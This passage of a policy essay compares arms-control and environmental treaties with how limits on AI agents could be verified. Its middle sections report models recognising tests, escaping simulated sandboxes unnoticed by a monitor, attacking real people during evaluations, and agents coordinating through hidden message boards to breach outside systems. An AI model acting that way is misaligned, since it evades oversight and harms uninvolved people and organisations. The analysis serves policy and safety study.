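The study's categories rely heavily on judgement. Vaynman and Volpe score each attribute only as high or low, and they decide when a technology has moved from one group to another. The group with the best prospects contains just two episodes. In several other episodes, such as hypersonic vehicles, they accept that states had other reasons not to agree, so those episodes neither support nor contradict the theory. The theory holds politics constant, but political conditions varied between the historical cases, and some of the agreements they count were terms that victors imposed on a defeated country. The outcome they explain is whether states reached an agreement and what kind, which is a lower standard than whether the harm fell.

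Chemical weapons are the most awkward case. Vaynman and Volpe class them as indistinguishable because the same plants and ingredients can serve civilian and military purposes, and as niche because only specialised military units used them. But the civilian chemical industry is widespread. Biological weapons also combine narrow military use with wide civilian use, yet Vaynman and Volpe place them in the group with the worst prospects from 1953 onwards. If chemical weapons belonged in that group too, the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its thousands of inspections, would be a serious counterexample.

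One defence of the classification is that states guard military secrets more closely than commercial ones, so military integration should count for more. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits this fairly well. Chemical companies worried about trade secrets and won limits on the inspections, but they did not stop the treaty. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

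The theory also helps explain why governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, decades before they banned possession. A mustard gas attack is easy to recognize, but a tank of thiodiglycol, which can be used to make mustard gas, could also be there for ordinary industrial purposes.

### Scores

These scores cover the trace a violation leaves, its attribution and the detection lag. The response to a violation depends more on politics than on observability, so it belongs with the penalty *L*.

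| Case | Trace | Attribution | Lag | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Strong: stations measured the global total before the protocol | Partial: only near suitable stations | Years, but the harm takes decades | Partial |
| Chemical weapons, use | Strong for large attacks | Partial: members had to create a team that could assign blame | Days or weeks to confirm, years to attribute | Partial |
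| Chemical weapons, hidden stocks | Weak outside declared sites | Easy once inspectors find them | More than a decade in Syria | Weak |
| Fishing | Partial for large boats, weak for small boats and catches | Weak without a transponder | Days for a boat, often never for its catch | Weak |

CFCs fall short of a strong rating because governments can tell that someone is cheating but can penalise only a violator they can identify, and roughly half of the excess CFC-11 remains unexplained. Chemical weapons rate as partial overall because a state can hide them for years but struggles to use them on a large scale without leaving evidence.

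Fishing scores weak on detection even though satellites can now detect most large boats in coastal waters. This ability came long after the main agreements, and it shows where a boat is, while most of the rules are about how much it catches.

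## Detecting that an AI agent exceeds its limits

Limits on AI agents are hard to check from outside for much the same reason that catch limits are. Outsiders can find a large data centre fairly easily, but they cannot see whether the agents running in it keep to their limits.

Someone checking whether an agent stays within its limits could examine the data centre, the training run that produced the model, the model's dispositions (what it tends to do when it has a chance to break a rule), or the agent's permissions and its conduct at work. The data centre is by far the easiest of these to observe, but a limit is meant to control the agent's conduct.

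### Data centres and training runs

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site needs 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 average American homes use. Satellites can photograph the building, the electricity company knows how much power it draws, and the chip supplier knows who bought the chips. Construction usually takes a year or more, so a government looking for large new sites should have months of warning.

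The training run is harder to detect, because a site that is training a model looks much like one that is serving customers. The best evidence is in the operator's records. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations. The 90-day run takes about 3 × 10^26 operations if each chip averages 4 × 10^14 a second. Operators would keep records that are hard to alter unnoticed, and a joint body would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match. Chips might also use cryptography to confirm how they had been used without revealing the training method. Inspectors could then learn of a run before it finished, which matters because the owner of a finished model can copy it.

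The number of operations is a good proxy for danger only for a while. If better methods halve the compute needed each year, after three years a developer could train an equally capable model on 12,500 chips instead of 100,000, and the run might fall below the threshold. Daley also points out that a model can gain new abilities without another training run, by using more compute to reason about each problem.

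### The same chips with or without limits

Even a perfect record of compute would be little help in determining whether agents are bounded, because the same model can run on the same chips with or without limits. A restriction on permissions may be a few lines in a settings file, and in Claude Code a single option removes it. A limit trained into the model takes more work to remove, but doing so still requires only a tiny fraction of the original training compute. Neither change would be visible from outside the building. The agent may not need a large building, since a server with eight such chips draws about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric kettles.

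Bounded agents are therefore very hard to distinguish from unbounded ones. A deployer can remove an agent's limits in minutes, whereas a state would need months or years to turn a space launch site into a missile base. Agents are also in wide civilian use, so in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme they belong with cyber weapons and drones, the group with the worst prospects for agreement.

A cap on an agent's compute is easier to check than a cap on how much it aims to achieve, because only compute use leaves a record with the cloud company that bills for it. Similarly, a closed fishing area is easier to police than a catch limit.

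### Tests of a model's dispositions

To study a model's dispositions, testers give it tasks in which it could break a rule and record how often it does. A low rate can be misleading if the model recognised the test and behaved better because of it.

A tester who sees no violations in 1,000 independent runs can normally be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 0.3%. If the agent recognised 900 of those runs as tests and always behaved well in them, only the other 100 would be informative, and the tester could rule out only rates above about 3%. At a 3% rate, an agent that ran a million times a day would break its limits in 30,000 of those runs.

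Models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one evaluation. Such a suspicion may not change what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audits, in which an AI investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity and a second model judged whether awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. It judged that this had happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how those choices changed, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the results.

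Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness affects how confident it can be in a model's safety. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. This shows how much a model can now do without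 leaving a written record, although solving a problem this way is not the same as planning a violation.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. These figures show what the model can do when told to escape, which may differ from what it would do unprompted, and AISI had switched off its usual safeguards. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

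A model's written reasoning can be misleading even when there is plenty of it. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models, and recommend that testers count such behaviour as evidence of a real fault even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

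Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity directly, might eventually avoid these problems. Anthropic already uses interpretability tools in its audits, for example to measure test awareness, but that measurement still relied on a second model to interpret the readings.

Outsiders usually need the developer's permission to do any of this. The Financial Times revealed in September that Anthropic had not given AISI early access to Mythos 5.1 (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

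### Agents that left their test environments

An agent's operator can log every command the agent runs, but outsiders see only the effects and may not know that an agent caused them. Several incidents in 2026 show how much outsiders depend on what developers choose to tell them.

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems in July, stopped it, and reported it on 16 July. *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Hugging Face could tell the attacker was an autonomous agent but not which model was behind it. OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed. One OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May. Another found related activity on 27 June, after an automated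 alert, and the message board had an outage on 5 July. The attack came on 11 July, and OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

Detecting Anthropic's cases depended even more on self-reporting. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the company began to search its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found that Claude models had entered or interacted with the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations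 had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

The first search missed a fourth case, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found it in August and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An outside inspector would need the company's records and a great deal of compute to do such a search.

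In one case outsiders did identify the developer. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, found about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were doing ordinary web research and had used the wiki to share answers. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the researchers published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the company already knew, because its computers had visited the wiki, and that disclosure should be compulsory. The researchers were lucky that the posts were public and that the agents had named their developer.

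| Incident | When it happened | Who identified the agents publicly | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 2026, after activity from May | OpenAI | 21 July |
| German wiki | May to July 2026 | Outside researchers | 4 September |
| Three Anthropic tests | Before late July 2026 | Anthropic | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic test | January 2026 | Anthropic | 9 September |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | July 2026 | AISI | 4 August |

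In four of the five rows, the public learned whose agents were responsible from the organisation running them. One of these organisations was AISI, a government body testing another company's model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The table can include only known incidents, so it cannot show how many others developers did not disclose or never noticed.

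These incidents happened during tests or research, often with safeguards off, so they may be poor evidence of how often customers' agents break their limits. OpenAI claims in its report on the Hugging Face attack that its product guardrails would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. But OpenAI was running the agents itself and had every record, whereas a developer has no record of what an open-weight model does on a deployer's own server.

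Outside investigators have so far worked on the companies' terms. OpenAI invited three researchers, two from the evaluation nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face attack. Jackson and Ford report that the three had six days, could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects better terms in future.

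### The European response and the incentive to disclose

The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the law applies, and that some argue a research exemption covers this kind of testing.

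Penalizing a company for violations it discloses can discourage disclosure. Suppose outsiders would discover a hidden violation one time in ten, and the penalty would then be 40. The expected penalty for staying silent is 4, so a company that cares only about penalties will report itself only if the penalty for a disclosed violation is below 4. A regulator that wants honest reports therefore has to punish concealment much more heavily than the violation itself, or find more of the hidden violations.

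Companies may also be unsure what to report. OpenAI said in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that does not look like an ordinary security breach, and that it was working on one.

### How quickly agents act

Agents can do a lot before anyone understands what is happening. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents began posting links on the German wiki on 24 May, and a human moderator started to clean up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, or 77 an hour. They stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut them down.

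If that is right, OpenAI took about four weeks to stop the activity, and the public learned of it nearly 11 weeks after that. Most of the time before outsiders found out was therefore a delay in disclosure, which better monitoring inside the company would not have shortened. A delay of years was tolerable for CFC-11, but an attack on a company's computers can do its harm in days or hours.

Monitoring an agent while it works can help the operator detect a violation sooner. After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). But Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories have locked down their test environments faster than they have improved their ability to detect a loss of control.

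Some limits work even if nobody is monitoring the agent. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model accidentally broke its target and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept it going. It then entered an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information. The session ended when the model reached its limit on tokens (the units of text it processes), about seven months before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incident. A lower limit might have prevented the harm.

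### Oversight, proofs and infrastructure

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper published in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) start by asking how governments can turn their goals into concrete, checkable claims. For example, "No agent on these servers can send money without a person's approval" is much better than "Our agents are safe", which is too vague to check. The paper discusses three approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and each would contribute something different to a rule about bounded agents.

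Oversight means that people with access examine the system, its records or its developer, as METR and AISI do. They can judge whether a limit is adequate, but they may learn secrets, and they see only what the developer shows them.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. In principle, an operator could use one to prove that a server had run an approved program, including its limits, while keeping the program's data private. The proof would not show that the limits were good, or that no other server was running a different program.

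Infrastructure includes chips, data centres and their power and network connections. Checks on these can help find the other servers, but by themselves they provide little information about which program is running. Combining all three would cover more of these gaps. Shih and colleagues caution that some of the methods are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

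### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley mainly argues that better monitoring can make an agreement less likely. His arms control example is the 1963 test ban negotiations. Seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so both sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, rather than a scientific finding. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

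Daley expects a feedback loop in checking compliance with AI agreements. A state that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can speed up the loop, because software that finds a forbidden training run can also infer how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to worry about what future systems might be able to learn from data it hands over today.

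This loop builds on the transparency-security trade-off, but the history of missile treaties suggests that it is avoidable. The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory also improved monitoring, and it helped the two sides agree because it revealed so little else. Daley similarly wants monitoring systems to be "filterable", so that evidence of compliance can be separated from other secrets and the inspected state can check what inspectors have collected. He accepts that nobody has shown this to be possible against a hostile state.

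Daley's test case is fairly easy because it covers only the declaration of large training runs and does not limit what the models do. To check an agent's conduct, an inspector might have to see the files it opened and the messages it sent, which could include customers' data or military plans. The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting sensitive information is therefore likely to be worse for limits on agents than for limits on compute.

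### Whether imperfect detection is enough

One reply is that a restraint regime does not need certainty. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint requires each side to be confident enough that the other is also constrained, which is less than trust. The compliance rule supports this, since the producer in the earlier example complies once the chance of detection reaches 25%.

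Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest verification system in each of three kinds of nuclear agreement had no known major failures, and that each had replaced a weaker system. An early version of the international inspection system focused on the nuclear sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, but the programmes it missed all ended or came to light before producing a weapon. After Iraq came close to producing one, governments greatly strengthened the inspections. Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI and giving it the authority to close gaps quickly.

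The record may look better than it was, because it leaves out violations that nobody discovered. Baker's recommendations also concern training models on industrial numbers of chips, where a violation takes a long time. Suppose monitors have a 10% chance each month of noticing a continuing violation. They would have a 92% chance of finding a secret data centre within two years and about a 27% chance within three months, which is enough to deter the producer in the example. If a violation lasts only one day, the chance of noticing it is about 0.35%, and the penalty would have to be more than 2,800 to outweigh a gain of 10.

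Imperfect detection could be enough to enforce limits on data centres and large training runs. It could also deter a firm from using unbounded agents every day for years, because the chance of being caught grows with each use. It offers little protection against a single attack that is over in hours.

### Scores

No international system for checking these things exists yet, so the scores describe what outsiders could observe if a regime began now.

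| What outsiders check | Trace | Attribution | Lag | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Strong: buildings, power use and chip sales | Usually clear from ownership | Months, but construction takes longer | Strong |
| Training runs | Partial: mostly in the operator's records | Clear at one site, harder if several share a run | Possibly days, if operators report continuously | Partial |
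| Model dispositions | Weak: tests need the developer's consent, and models often suspect them | Clear, since testers know the model | Days or weeks, again for each new version | Weak |
| Permissions and conduct | Weak: the operator has the logs and others see only the effects | Mostly from the operator's own disclosure | Days to months, while harm can take hours | Weak |

A rule that agents must be bounded depends on the last two rows, so bounded agents rate as weak on detection overall. An agreement on the size of training runs would be much easier to police, but every developer could comply and still sell unbounded agents.

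## How well the three conditions explain other agreements

Three cases chosen with hindsight can make almost any explanation look good. Suppose a researcher starts with 14 features that might explain successful restraint, and a coin toss decides whether each feature is present in each case. With three cases, there is an 85% chance that at least one feature matches the outcomes perfectly, compared with under 3% with nine cases. Fourteen is a realistic number, since CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, describes one list of six features and another of eight for arms control alone.

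### Six more agreements

| Agreement | Substitute | Few producers with an interest in compliance | Detection | Did the harm fall? | Do the conditions fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, worldwide from 2002 | Strong | Partial | Strong | Yes | Yes |
| Fur seal treaty, 1911 | Strong | Partial | Strong | Yes, until 1941 | Yes |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Partial | Partial | Partial | For about 14 years | Roughly |
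| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partly | Partly |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Partial | Weak | Partial | Yes, with a later reversal | No, it did better than they suggest |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Weak | Weak | Partial | No | Yes |

No global treaty bans leaded petrol. A partnership led by the UN Environment Programme began to campaign against it in 2002, when more than 100 countries still sold it, and Algeria became the last to stop in 2021. Refiners could raise the octane of petrol in other ways for a cent or two a litre, and anyone could test a sample from a pump. Innospec, the main remaining maker of the lead additive, had no interest in compliance, and in 2010 it admitted bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales. It failed to prevent the phase-out because governments could ban the fuel at home. Lead also mostly harms people in the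 country that burns it, so many governments had reason to act alone, and the collective action problem was fairly mild.

The fur seal treaty banned hunting at sea, where hunters killed many nursing mothers and lost many of the animals they shot. Hunting continued on the breeding islands, where hunters could easily pick out young males, so this substitute supplied the same skins more cheaply. The United States and Russia owned the main islands and gave Canada and Japan each 15% of their skins. Without these shares, Canada and Japan would have had little reason to stop hunting at sea. Patrols could seize sealing ships, and members closed their markets to skins without an official mark. The herd on the American islands grew from at most a few hundred thousand to well over a million. Japan left in 1941, complaining that the seals ate its fish.

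The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of five powers. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that scholars consider it both the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most violations. Two American carriers came close to 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% over its announced size. The paper also lists the battleship Yamato, but Japan began building it after the treaty had expired. Spies could count battleships but could not determine their tonnage, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Navies also had a substitute in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, but building them shifted the arms race to cruisers instead of ending it. In 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

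The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly 190 members and no inspectors. Nuclear and conventional weapons were good enough substitutes for the United States to give up germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. The Soviet Union had the same substitutes but secretly expanded its programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not settle the question until the 1990s. Weak detection helps explain how the Soviet Union got away with this, but not why most other members seem to have complied. Detection is likely to stay weak, since *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes consensus on new obligations as difficult to reach.

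Antipersonnel mines cost a few dollars each, more than 50 countries have made them, and armed groups can improvise them. The Mine Ban Treaty allows partial substitutes, such as mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. Casualties make the use of mines obvious, but members report on their own stockpiles and nobody inspects them. Judged by the three conditions, the treaty should have achieved little. Yet after campaigners made the weapon shameful, members destroyed more than 50 million mines, several countries outside the treaty stopped exporting them, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. Casualties have since risen, mainly because of new wars. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left the treaty by early 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which never joined.

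Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and developing countries had no targets. The countries that stayed in all met their targets, some by buying credits and others because their industry had collapsed with the Soviet bloc. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Fossil fuels had few cheap substitutes at the time, and every economy produces emissions. Governments could calculate emissions from fuel fairly reliably, though not those from forests and soils, so detection was not the main problem.

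Including CFCs, chemical weapons and fisheries, there are nine cases. The substitutes condition fits the outcomes best, because it is weak only for fisheries and Kyoto, the two clear failures. Having few producers with an interest in compliance fits less well because of the Mine Ban Treaty, and detection fits less well because violations were easier to detect for Kyoto than for biological weapons. But anyone who scores these cases already knows how they ended, and "partial" covers a wide range. A stricter scorer could rate the substitutes for land mines as weak because five armies wanted the mines back, and then weak substitutes would no longer be limited to the clear failures.

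### A statistical study of treaties

In 2022, Steven Hoffman led a synthesis of quantitative research on the effects of treaties, which Poirier and Hoffman summarise for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team looked for every quantitative study of a treaty among more than two countries. According to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Mathieu Poirier, it searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only about 82 of them gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

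Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few seemed to do harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, and the studies associated it with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing little will happen if they ignore them.

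The team also compared four ways of holding members to a treaty. Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they provided for enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by a few countries also seemed to do better than those negotiated by hundreds, perhaps because a large group has to weaken the text until everyone accepts it.

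To combine studies of such different things, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). This shows how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. A treaty that cut pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, would score 4, while one that cut it by 20%, with a standard error of 15 points, would score only 1.3. A treaty with a large effect that is hard to measure can look like a failure, and Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may lack good studies.

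The synthesis does not cover substitutes or two-party agreements such as the 1987 missile treaty. Its finding on small negotiating groups gives some support to the idea that having few producers helps, though a treaty with few parties may still have to control thousands of firms. Its finding on transparency is a reason for caution about relying on detection. A duty to report differs from a physical trace that outsiders can see, but the result fits the compliance rule, since detection without a penalty deters nobody.

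Trade treaties are an exception because they worked with or without formal enforcement. This may be because a government can respond to a trade violation by closing its own market to the violator's goods. Retaliating in kind doesn't work against a government that abuses its citizens, because another government wouldn't put pressure on it by abusing its own. If so, enforcement matters in trade too, but the treaty doesn't need a clause providing for it.

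### Perceived harm, clear rules and reciprocity

Scharre and Lamberth divide their criteria for arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible people think it is. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it in practice, whether they can verify each other's compliance and how many states have to take part. The last two criteria closely match the conditions of observable violations and concentrated producers. Substitutes affect military value, since a weapon is worth less if something else can do its job.

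Perceived harm is not one of the three conditions, which assume that somebody wants restraint. Scharre and Lamberth do not think perceived harm is enough by itself to produce restraint. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but states with nuclear weapons have kept them because nothing else is as effective. Horror matters more when states lose little by giving up the weapon. Governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently but allowed lasers that dazzle them temporarily, which serve much the same purpose.

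Clear rules also help. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans, such as "no gas", have generally lasted better than rules that permit a weapon for some purposes. Before the Second World War, governments tried to limit how submarines could attack merchant ships and where aircraft could drop bombs, and these limits collapsed under the pressure of fighting. The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were much more complicated, but they had only two parties and applied in peacetime. A rule of "no AI" would lack this clarity, because there is no agreed definition of AI.

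Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states have broken formal treaties and kept informal understandings, and they attribute much of the difference to reciprocity. Before the 1925 ban on poison gas took effect, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each declared that the ban would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. Reciprocity can also make an agreement collapse faster. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that arms control is harder to maintain when one state's defection gives others a reason to defect, as has happened with land mines along the Russian border.

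The three conditions mostly leave out the penalty for cheating (*L* in the compliance rule), which covers reciprocity and enforcement. This is their most important gap, as Syria's largely unpunished chemical attacks show.

### Restraint without a treaty

Some technologies go unused even though no agreement forbids them. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023), from the research group AI Impacts, draws on Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

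Two of these cases fit the three conditions better than one might expect. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn coal or gas, few companies can build a reactor, and none could build one secretly. Drug companies can test vaccines in ordinary trials, and they have to show regulators their results. But the conditions only made it easier to enforce rules that existed for other reasons. Korzekwa thinks social norms and regulation reinforced each other. Public alarm led to strict rules, and breaking them then became disgraceful. Regulators also had reason to be cautious because the public blames them for accidents but gives them little credit for useful approvals.

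Geoengineering is a harder case for the three conditions. Korzekwa estimates that cooling the planet, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Many countries could afford it, and nothing else would cool the planet as quickly. For years a taboo among climate scientists discouraged even research. After the prominent chemist Paul Crutzen broke it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in about two years. Norms can therefore hold back something cheap and valuable, at least for a while, but one respected person can weaken them. (Since 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, has released small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons.)

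Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone was strongly tempted. Society might gain trillions, but a company that used the technology might earn very little of that. If so, *g* is small for each actor, and we learn little from its restraint.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects many more examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), including radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet version of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because a weapon nobody built leaves little trace in history. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

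But a list of abandoned technologies has the opposite bias, since it leaves out every dangerous technology that governments did build. Treaties and public pressure ended some of the abandoned projects, but others ended because of cost, infighting or better alternatives. Nuclear-powered bombers, for example, had little purpose once long-range missiles worked. Past restraint was easier when a project took years to pay off and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas considers these features absent or weaker for AI.

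### Problem difficulty and treaty design

A regime can look well designed because its problem was easy to solve. Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues tried to allow for this in a 2002 comparison of environmental regimes. They rated how much the members' incentives conflicted, how uncertain the science was and how much capacity the members had to solve the problem.

Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, argues that the difficulty of a problem affects the design of a treaty as well as its success. Governments tend to ban a harmful activity when affordable alternatives exist, and only to slow its growth when they don't. A limited number of plants made ozone-depleting substances, whereas millions of people could trade in endangered species. This made the ozone rules easier to enforce, but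 it also affected which enforcement rules governments chose to write. If treaties with strong rules do better, it is therefore hard to tell how much of their success comes from the rules rather than from an easier problem.

The same objection applies to the synthesis that Hoffman led. Governments may agree to enforcement mainly when they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is, or only when they expect serious cheating, which would make it look less useful. Mitchell recommends comparing treaties that deal with nearly identical problems, such as the various agreements on high-seas tuna fishing. Leaded petrol and land mines differ in so many ways that almost any of the differences could explain the results.

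A treaty can also help create the three conditions, in which case they cannot fully explain why it succeeded. Dugoua found that research on CFC substitutes grew rapidly only after the Montreal Protocol, and the agreement to share seal skins gave Canada and Japan their interest in protecting seals.

### Whether high compliance means anything

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes are the best-known members of what critics call the managerial school, which holds that states usually mean to keep their treaties and that help works better than punishment when they don't. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) accept that nobody can prove this tendency statistically, but defend it as a useful assumption. Governments lack the resources to weigh the pros and cons of every treaty each day, so officials follow the existing rules. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and negotiating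 can change how they see those interests. States usually fall short because the wording is unclear, because they lack money or skilled staff, or because of social or economic changes beyond their control.

Downs and colleagues think that states comply with treaties because they promise little. They compare states to an orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it now plays easier pieces. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

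A model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. A deeper tariff cut benefits both sides, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. A cut of 5% is stable if each side would respond to cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

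The history of arms control gives this argument some support. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at about the level the two sides had already planned. SALT II would have let their total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50% to 70%. Trade provides a better test, because the rules became stricter over time. Under the old GATT agreement, a government could veto a ruling against itself, and members authorised sanctions only once. When they agreed to deeper cuts in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where sanctions could go ahead unless every member objected. (The United States later blocked appointments to its appeals body, which stopped working in 2019.)

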